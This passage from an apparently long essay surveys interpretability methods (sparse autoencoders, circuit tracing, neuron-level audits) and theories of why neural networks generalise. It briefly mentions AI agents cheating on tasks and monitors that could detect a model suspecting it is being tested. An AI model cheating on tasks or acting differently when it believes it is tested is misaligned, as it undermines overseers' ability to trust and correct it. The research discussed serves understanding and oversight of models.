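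In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found thousands of features, many of them readable. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted millions of features from commercial models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an image model, into cleaner features.

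These results show that large models contain many patterns that people can understand and use to change the output. This only partly supports the second premise, which also requires that the readable parts account for what the model does. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, as conceding that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

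It is also unclear whether a dictionary lists the model's own parts or only divides up its activations in one convenient way. Training a sparse autoencoder is sensitive to its starting values and the strength of the penalty. Barez and colleagues describe features that duplicate or absorb one another. A general feature for dogs, for instance, may not activate on the word "poodle" because a narrower feature for poodles already includes its direction. According to *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability methods, different teams' feature maps of the same model did not match.

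Sparse autoencoders fitted to language models with random parameters can score about as well on common summary measures as those fitted to trained models. Random models have learned nothing, so some of the structure must come from the text itself or from the method. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but a high score doesn't prove that a given feature does. Christopher Potts's *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect concepts in a model and steer its output.

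### Tracing one answer through the model

Even a perfect dictionary would not explain how features work together. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for this called circuit tracing, which *Circuit Tracing* demonstrates on an 18-layer language model. It explains one output on one prompt:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
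2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model made of features that people may be able to read.
3. For the chosen prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and fix the attention patterns at their original values. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes this corrected version as a local replacement model. On that prompt, its output is the same as the original model's.
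4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature. With the attention patterns fixed, this is the feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
5. They remove the weak connections, label the remaining features and group similar ones. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the output.
6. They change the important features in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

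For instance, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature. If a second feature adds 0.5, the first supplies three quarters of the total.

One graph concerned a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model, Claude, had written any of the second line. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* recounts that the researchers could steer how the line ended by removing the "rabbit" features or inserting "green". This is good evidence that the model had chosen a possible rhyme in advance, because the researchers intervened in the original model and not only in the replacement.

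Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer, while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. This is the beginning of the kind of account that should be possible if the complexity view is right. It also shows why researchers can't assume that a model adds by carrying digits, as children learn to do at school.

Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. At three hours each, a million prompts would take about 1,500 years of full-time work, and at the 2025 success rate most of the graphs would not give satisfying insight. Researchers could hand much of this work to AI systems, so the number of hours matters less than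 whether the method works on the other three quarters of prompts.

Some of the gaps come from the method's design. For example, because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph can't show why an attention head selected one token over another. Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit-finding methods explain how a model chose a single token. Much of what users care about, such as whether an agent cheats on a task, develops over thousands of tokens.

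A graph can also predict a model's output correctly while misrepresenting how the model computes it. For example, a model might compute B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can learn a single feature for A that contributes directly to C. This needs fewer active features, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Removing B from the model would eliminate C, but the graph implies that C would survive. An experiment on the original model would expose the mistake, but only if someone thought to remove B. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this problem in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder turned long chains of steps into sums of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

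### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron famous, and he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables, but not to a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

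Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counted "neuron poles", apparently because a neuron can mean one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. In passages quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

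He attributes the offshoots to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training to things that resemble what it already detects. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated things in the same neurons because they rarely occur together. Researchers can test the two hypotheses against each other because they predict different relationships among a neuron's meanings.

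One neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on strings of apparently random characters. Once decoded, the strings turned out to contain words with "pr". This is better evidence than finding a theme in a set of pictures, because the decoded text could easily have had nothing to do with "pr".

Cammarata also thinks the work will get easier as it goes on. Each neuron that people understand limits what the neurons connected to it could mean, as a solved crossword clue limits the answers that cross it. He adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right on both points, size is less of an obstacle than the complexity view assumes, and mapping a whole network may be easier than searching for one fuzzy concept such as deception.

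Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he objects that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. A clever observer can connect almost any two things, so the more offshoots Cammarata allows, the easier it is to fit a neuron under one concept. Cammarata could test for this by mixing examples from unrelated neurons, asking the same judges or AI tools to name the main concept, and counting how often they succeed. If they named one for 80% of the mixtures, then a 90% success rate on real neurons would be weak evidence that those neurons have single meanings.

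In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Using newer AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error, about four percentage points either way, is too small to explain the difference. But Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and the recent high percentages do not measure the same thing. Better tools probably account for some of the increase, and a more generous standard for some of the rest.

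Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. He worries that researchers cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different in combination with one for socks. Similarly, the V-shape neuron's label doesn't explain how a later layer combines it with other neurons to tell a cat from a car. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, which form more than a trillion pairs. Even if only 2% of the neurons remained unexplained, that would be over 30,000, and a rare but dangerous behaviour might depend on a few of them.

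Independent work supports using neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced circuits through MLP neurons and found that they performed as well as equally sparse circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. It also reproduced earlier findings that had relied on cross-layer transcoders. These tests measure whether a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement about what a neuron means.

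Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper. His evidence makes the second premise more plausible than it seemed a few years ago, at least for individual parts. He has not yet shown that people can assemble 1.6 million labelled parts into an account of how the model behaves.

### Complete explanation or practical tools

Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims to develop methods that help with particular safety tasks. Cammarata's hope of understanding a whole network is ambitious in this sense.

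In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind now judges interpretability methods by whether they help with safety tasks that researchers can test on current models.

This choice is some evidence against the third premise, because specialists at a leading AI company decided that their effort was better spent on narrower goals. It does not show that complete explanation is impossible, since a team that wants results soon may reasonably set aside a project that would succeed in ten years. Cammarata's less demanding method might also change that decision.

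Some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary text. A monitor could then detect that a model suspects it is being tested, without anyone knowing how the model reached that suspicion. Users would have to trust the tool producing the descriptions, which is usually a neural network itself. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which tools of this kind did not help AI agents predict a model's behavior in altered situations any better than reading the transcript did. The descriptions may still be useful for other purposes, but their fluency does not show that they are accurate.

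### What hardness results prove

Mathematical results bear on the third premise too. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham asked how much computation it takes to find circuits in MLP networks. One such problem is to find the smallest set of neurons that produces the same output as the full network on a given input. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ sets to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that for many problems of this type, even algorithms that avoid checking every set cannot be efficient on every network, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that P is not equal to NP. Many of the problems stay hard when researchers accept an approximate answer or limit features of the network such as its depth.

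These worst-case results show that every fast method fails on some networks, but those networks may be contrived ones that training never produces. Software routinely solves scheduling and chip-design problems with huge numbers of variables, although the general problem behind them is also hard in the worst case. Training is an even closer parallel. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that finding parameters that fit a set of examples is hard in the worst case even for a network with three neurons, yet gradient descent fits networks with billions of parameters.

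The hardness results mean that nobody should expect a tool that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network, but they don't show that people will never understand large models. Supporters of the complexity view have to argue that trained networks have some structure that makes them easier to understand than the worst case. Any explanation of why they have this structure would probably have to mention training.

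Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems that are still worth solving. For instance, researchers can switch off neurons one at a time until the output first changes. The neurons still on just before that change form a working circuit, and at least one of them is essential to it. For 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs of the model. The circuit may be much larger than necessary, but someone who wants to know where to intervene may not need the smallest one.

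### Several explanations for one network

Finding a circuit quickly would not settle whether it is the right explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions, which take combinations of true and false inputs and return true or false. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation and check each against standards used in mechanistic interpretability.

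Researchers found that explanations were not unique at any stage. Several circuits within one network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. When the researchers started from a possible algorithm and looked for it in the activations, more than one algorithm matched the network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

Several explanations can fit the same network for at least two reasons. The network may contain two copies of the same calculation, either of which is enough. Both circuits exist, so an explanation can include both. Explanations that propose different algorithms are harder to reconcile. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "at least one is true, but not both" or as "A is true without B, or B is true without A". These give the same answer for every input but use different steps. If both match the activations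 equally well, the usual tests cannot show which steps the network carries out.

It isn't obvious how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues suggest that for practical purposes an explanation may only have to predict the network's behaviour and help people change it, and several explanations could do both. The danger is greater in large models. Nobody can test every input, so two explanations may agree on all the prompts that researchers tried and disagree on others, as different pairs of parameters did in the toy network with one training example. Testing more interventions would eliminate some of the competing explanations. But the experiments are evidence against the third premise's assumption that enough analysis will converge on a single account. It is unknown how far the problem extends to large language models.

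### Complete data on a known machine

People who try to understand a neural network have no known correct explanation to check their conclusions against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by studying a machine that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, so they had the kind of complete data that neuroscientists want from brains.

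Then they applied standard methods from neuroscience. They removed transistors one at a time, as if studying patients with brain injuries, and found some whose removal stopped only one of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to use at a critical moment and the others don't, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They found strong relationships, although these transistors are not there to represent brightness. Another method reduced the activity of the whole chip to a few underlying patterns. Some patterns corresponded to the chip's clock and to the signal that sets whether it reads from memory or writes to it. These are real parts of the design, but someone who didn't already know about clocks and memory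 would have had trouble recognising them.

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure in the data without revealing how the chip organises its processing. An engineer would describe the chip as transistors that form logic gates, gates that form adders and registers, and registers that execute instructions. None of the analyses produced that description, and more data would not have helped because the data were already complete.

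Interpretability researchers use close relatives of the three methods when they delete neurons, look for the inputs that activate them most, and reduce activations to a smaller set of patterns. The brightness result shows why labeling a neuron by what makes it fire can be misleading. However, circuit tracing goes further than anything Jonas and Kording tried, because it follows how parts affect one another and tests the result with targeted changes. The chip was also designed with a strict hierarchy, which a trained network may not have. The experiment shows that those particular methods can fail even with perfect data, but it doesn't show that all data analysis must fail.

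Still, it casts doubt on the idea that tools and labour are enough. The analyses lacked a set of concepts. People who know about logic gates can check the wiring for them. Similarly, researchers used mathematics they already knew to fully reverse-engineer a small network that does arithmetic.

This requires a theory of the trained network, which is somewhat different from the theory of training that is missing according to the theory-gap view. Engineers can explain how the 6502 works without knowing how its designers arrived at the layout, because they have a theory of digital circuits that applies to the finished machine. A comparable theory of trained networks would specify what their parts are and how those parts combine, and researchers might develop it without explaining why gradient descent succeeds.

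For neural networks, a theory of what the trained model's activations mean may be hard to separate from a theory of training. Superposition and recursive generalisation are claims about what a neuron's activation means, but also about what training does with limited space and with similar inputs. Given the same activations, someone who expects superposition will look for directions that separate cats from cars, while someone who expects recursive generalisation will look for what cats and cars have in common. Better evidence about how gradient descent builds features would help researchers decide which to look for.

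## Why gradient descent finds models that generalise

On the theory-gap view, the main thing missing is an account of how gradient descent arrives at a network that works. The argument runs as follows:

1. A large network could fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and many of them would fail on new data.
2. Gradient descent usually ends at parameters that work on new data.
3. No existing theory derives this success from the architecture, the data and the update rule.
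4. Dissecting the finished model would not explain it either, because a list of the model's parts describes where training ended and not why it ended there.

If all four premises are true, large models will stay poorly understood even if interpretability researchers succeed completely. The first two are observations that few people dispute, at least for overparameterised networks. The third is more controversial. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that years of effort had greatly improved researchers' understanding but had not produced a satisfactory explanation. Others think statisticians have had the explanation for decades.

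### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training examples. In the simplest case, someone picks a model before looking at any data and then tests it on n random examples. The chance that its error rate on those examples falls below its true error rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples, the chance of a gap of one percentage point or more is less than 1 in 20,000.

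Training complicates this, because gradient descent picks the model after using the examples. The model may owe its good score to luck, just as one person in a million will probably guess 20 coin tosses in a row. To allow for luck, the theorem adds up the chances for every model that training could have produced. If there are M of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ all of them satisfy

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

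A network with 5 million parameters of 32 bits each takes 160 million bits to write down, so M is 2 to the power of 160 million. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the square root in the bound is about 33. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is true but places no useful limit on the network's error.

This version gives every model in the class the same penalty. Another version gives each model a penalty that depends on K, the number of bits in its own shortest description:

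true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A model whose shortest description is 160 million bits still has a penalty of 33. But a model in the same class that can be described in 10,000 bits has a penalty of about 0.26. If it makes no mistakes on the training examples, we can be 95% confident that it will get at most 26% of new ones wrong. The penalty stays below 1 only for descriptions of up to about 144,000 bits, which is less than three bits per training example. People also have to choose the description language before they see the data. Otherwise they could choose one that describes their preferred model in a single bit.

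### Networks that fit random labels

Theorists in the mid-2010s hoped to find a measure by which the whole class of networks was simpler than its number of parameters suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that no such measure could be enough to explain generalisation. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and gave every image a random label. The labels then had nothing to do with the images, so a network could get them right only by memorising them.

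A network with 1.6 million parameters learned all the random labels, with no change to the training settings. It got 9.78% of test images right, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image but got 85.75% of the test images right. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

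The same architecture and update rule produced a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the class of models must allow for the gap of 90, so it cannot guarantee a gap as small as 14. This rules out the two best-known measures of a class, VC dimension (the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way) and Rademacher complexity (how well its models can fit random labels). Zhang and colleagues also reject uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, because it does not depend on the labels either.

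Another possible explanation was explicit regularisation, the techniques that developers add to discourage overfitting. Weight decay, for example, pulls the weights towards zero. Test accuracy was 89.05% with weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the images, and 85.75% without either, so these techniques help but cannot be the main reason that the network generalises.

The experiment does not rule out explaining generalisation with measures that depend on the trained network, such as the size of its weights or their distance from their starting values. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a blog post reviewing the field, describes two setbacks for this approach. In one, Jiang and colleagues compared many measures on real networks and found several for which networks with better values had larger gaps between training and test performance.

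The other setback came from Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter in 2019. Most bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means proving that the training error is close to the true error for every model in a set at once. Shrinking the set to only the models that gradient descent would reach can tighten such a bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an overparameterised problem where even this fails. Every model that gradient descent reaches does well on new data on average, but for each one there are other possible training sets on which it would do badly, and together these are too likely to ignore. A uniform bound has to cover those mismatches, so it is large even though the models generalise. Other theorists later avoided the problem by introducing an additional set of models, so the result rules out only one method of proof.

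### Error that falls twice

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern called double descent. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak when the model has barely enough parameters to fit every training example, and then falls again as more are added. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which they attributed to overfitting.

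It occurs even in linear regression, where a short calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 training examples with random noise in their answers, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights is chosen. With p parameters, the noise adds an expected error of p/(99 − p) times the noise variance if p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) times the noise variance if p is above 101.

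| Parameters | Extra error due to noise, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

A model with 100 parameters has only one perfect fit, which often needs huge weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 parameters there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all its weights. Small weights may also miss part of the real pattern, an error the table leaves out, so the total error depends on the data.

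In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, even without a penalty on large weights. In the toy network, a and b always move by the same amount, so from (0, 0) they reach (1.5, 1.5), which has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits. From (3, −3) they would reach (4.5, −1.5) instead. A preference that comes from the update rule, with no explicit penalty, is called an implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reviews the usual view that some such bias is a key reason why deep networks generalise, although nobody has fully characterised it for them.

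### Wilson's case that old theory is enough

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this required new principles. Physicists had described double descent by 1989. Much simpler models can also memorise noise and still generalise, and bounds that theorists have known for decades cover both phenomena.

His central idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well, without ruling any of them out. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150. The fitting procedure minimises the error plus a penalty,

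Σⱼ 2ʲ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ, so each higher power costs twice as much as the one before. If the data follow a simple curve, the polynomial uses mostly low powers and generalises. If the data are pure noise, it uses whatever powers it needs to pass through every point. It can therefore memorise noise, as the networks in the random-label experiment did, but nobody finds it mysterious.

The description-length bound also gives the right result for random labels. A random choice among ten categories carries 3.3 bits, so a network that reproduces 50,000 of them needs a description of at least about 166,000 bits. Its penalty is then at least 1.07, which is above the highest possible error rate of 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for a network that gets 90% of new images wrong. A network that has learned the true labels may have a much shorter description. Wilson cites a bound of the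 same family that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. This is fairly close to the measured error of about 11% for the best network in the random-label paper when it trained on the true labels.

A preference for simple solutions helps only if the data are simple too. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible way of labelling the data. For each labelling that makes a method's guess about a new image correct, another differs only on that image and makes the guess wrong. In the toy network, (1.5, 1.5) is a poor solution if the true rule is to multiply the first input by 3. Wilson's argument therefore depends on the data as well as the network. He cites evidence that patterns with short descriptions are common in real data and that neural networks tend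 to learn them, which would explain why the same architectures work on text, images and tables.

This is a good answer to the claim that no theory covers generalisation in large networks. But to use the bound, researchers first train a network, then measure its training error, compress it and enter the file size in the formula. The result explains why a compressible network that fits its data will generalise, but not why training produced a compressible network, which is what premise 3 is about. Wilson doesn't claim that it does. He calls it an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, and says that researchers are at an early stage in understanding how scale has this effect.

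For language models, the bound may not even need compression. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes 512 billion bits to store at 16 bits per parameter, and it trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. If the tokens were independent, the penalty on its error rate in predicting the next token would be only 0.18. They aren't, so this is just a rough indication, but Wilson cites more careful bounds that do give guarantees for models with billions of parameters. Under such a bound, a model will do about as well on new text as on its training text. The bound doesn't explain why gradient descent gets the loss so low on both, or why the model can then do tasks unlike anything in the text.

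### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

One explanation of why training reaches simple solutions is that most solutions that fit the data are simple. Gradient descent would then need no special preference for simplicity, because almost any method that fits the data would also find a simple solution.

In a network with 100 weights, each of which can take ten values, a simple solution might fix 20 of the weights and work whatever the others are, while a complicated one might need exact values for 60. The simple solution corresponds to 10⁸⁰ settings of the weights and the complicated one to 10⁴⁰, so a random choice among settings that fit the data would land on the simple solution 10⁴⁰ times as often. The simple solution also has a shorter description, since the values of 20 weights take about 66 bits to specify and those of 60 take about 199. A tendency of networks to favour simple functions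 is called simplicity bias. The volume hypothesis is the related claim that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, a 2023 paper by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, tested this with a method called guess and check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, checked whether the network got all its training images right, and started again if it did not. The method is very slow. If networks labelled images from two categories at random, one in 65,536 would get 16 images right, and one in 4.3 billion would get 32 right. Chiang and colleagues therefore used at most 32 training images from two categories, and a network with over 10,000 parameters. They confirmed that such a network can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks they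 found by guessing did about as well on the test images as those trained by gradient descent, when the two had similar loss.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this match to the starting weights. Peleg and Hein trained networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, gradient descent scored 83.6% on test images and guessing scored 82.8%. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network gets every training image right, and training almost stops. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before.

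So gradient descent has a useful bias of its own, at least on these tasks. But random networks that fit just 16 images classified about 83% of new ones correctly, when chance was 50%, so much of the ability to generalise was present without gradient descent. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks did better only when trained by gradient descent, while adding layers made both methods worse.

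Guessing is impractical for larger training sets, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from physics to estimate what guessing would find. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. How strongly it must avoid each combination to visit them all equally often shows how many networks have that combination. The longest estimate took 645 hours. The table gives their results for the smallest network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The last column is calculated from those results.

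| Data | Training images | Test accuracy, typical random fit | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points | Errors of random fit ÷ errors of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
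| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They suggest that this reconciles the results of Peleg and Hein with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used more data and found that typical solutions often did as well as gradient descent or better. The clothes data support their conclusion, but the digit data are less convincing, because the gap in percentage points can shrink just because both methods are approaching 100%. The ratio of the random networks' errors to gradient descent's was higher with 600 digits than with 30. Networks with two-valued weights trained on 600 images are also very different from language models.

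### What theorists have proved about random solutions

Whether networks need gradient descent to generalise depends on their shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how to fill in a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The table has a simple hidden structure, as film ratings would if they depended on only a few tastes. The "network" multiplies several matrices of weights to produce the table.

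They proved that as these matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data. Roughly, each entry in a wide random product is a sum of so many independent terms that the entries are almost unrelated, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. They also proved that guess and check becomes perfect with enough layers, at least when the network is purely linear, because a product of many random matrices is dominated by a single pattern, which makes simple tables much more likely. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

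Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for standard networks, in which each unit replaces negative sums with zero. They suppose that a small network, with w units in each of d layers, can reproduce the true rule almost exactly. Then they consider a large network, W units wide and D layers deep, with parameters drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, its error on new data is at most

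w d W D / n

The proof copies the small network into part of the large one, then gives each spare unit a bias so negative that its output is always zero. The weights leading out of the spare units then have no effect and can take any value, so an enormous volume of parameter space gives networks that behave like the small one. Once there are enough examples, parameters that fit the data but generalise badly occupy a much smaller volume.

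Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units, about 9 million weights in all, and the small one has three layers of 10 units. The product w d W D is then 300,000, far below the number of weights. But the theorem would guarantee almost nothing if the smallest adequate network were nearly as large as the one developers train. That could be true of language, if Lillicrap and Kording are right that a network trained on a complex task has no compact description. Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that picking parameters at random is an unrealistic way to train.

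Random picking is unrealistic mainly because it would take far too long. A network that guessed among ten categories would label 600 images correctly about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Real networks picked at random would succeed more often than that, but still too rarely for anyone to train a useful model this way. Even if volume explains what a typical solution is like, we still need to know how gradient descent reaches a solution in a reasonable time, and whether that solution is typical.

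Pakman and colleagues also object that an explanation that stops at volume is weak. Whether a region of parameters generalises well depends on the test data, so saying that regions that generalise well are large is close to restating the puzzle. They regard large volume as a result of simplicity bias, which we can define without a test set.

### Measuring volume with singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume of good parameters shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. A comment on beren's *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* calls this relationship the core of the theory. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

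V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ (lambda) is the learning coefficient. For a bowl-shaped loss such as a² + b², the parameters with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. In the toy network, the loss is (a + b − 3)² and its minimum is a whole line. The good parameters form a strip along the line, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is one half. If the standard becomes 100 times stricter, the disc shrinks to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth.

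In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. By that measure, the toy network has two parameters but only one effective parameter. In this sense, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* asserts that overparameterised models are not really overparameterised.

The theory also describes a trade-off between fit and simplicity. It applies to a Bayesian learner, which picks parameters at random but favours those that fit the data better. With n examples, such a learner tends to end up in the region with the lowest value of

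n L + λ ln n

where L is the lowest average loss in that region. Take a simple region with L = 0.15 and λ = 50, and a complex one with L = 0.10 and λ = 1,000. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 495 and 7,008, so the learner prefers the simple region. With a million they are about 150,700 and 113,800, and it prefers the complex one. The switch comes at around 235,000 examples. So the theory can explain why a learner would start with a crude solution and move to a more accurate one as data accumulate.

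Many earlier accounts explained generalisation by flatness, the idea that gradient descent settles where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. But flatness depends partly on the choice of parameters used to describe the network. The function v·max(0, ux) is the same when u and v are both 1 as when u is 10 and v is 0.1, yet a small change in v has ten times the effect in the second case. The learning coefficient does not change under smooth changes of coordinates such as this rescaling of u and v.

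*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) tests a related result on networks with two, four and six linear layers. For each, the experimenters drew 1,000 random networks that nearly fit the data, and the errors on new data were consistent with the theorem's estimate of how many examples are enough. This is encouraging, but the networks were again drawn at random, and they were small and linear. Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, and it is not known how closely gradient descent resembles one in a large model. Further analysis is also needed to determine which regions a given body of text will produce and what their learning coefficients are.

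### A solvable model that doesn't overfit

The table for linear regression shows that extra parameters can reduce the harm from noise. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024), which received wide coverage in May 2026, explains this and related effects with a single idea. The paper studies ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The researchers chose it because no one can analyse a full-scale neural network exactly, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better*.

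Their idea comes from renormalisation, a technique that physicists use to absorb random fluctuations into the value of an existing quantity. In ridge regression, the fluctuations come from having a limited sample of data, and they act like an increase in the penalty. If r is the penalty that the researcher chooses, the effective penalty, κ (kappa), satisfies

κ = r + (κ/n) Σᵢ vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ)

where n is the number of examples and vᵢ is the variance of feature i, assuming that the features are uncorrelated. This holds when n and the number of features are both large. On average, the fit recovers a share vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ) of the true weight on each feature.

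Suppose that r is zero and p features all have a variance of 1. When p is greater than n, the solution is κ = p/n − 1. With 100 examples and 100 features there is no effective penalty, which is why the error peaks there. With 200 features κ is 1, and with 1,000 it is 9. A large model can therefore behave as if someone had added a penalty. But when κ is 9, the fit recovers only 10% of the true weights, so in this case the effective penalty that protects the model from noise also makes it miss most of the pattern.

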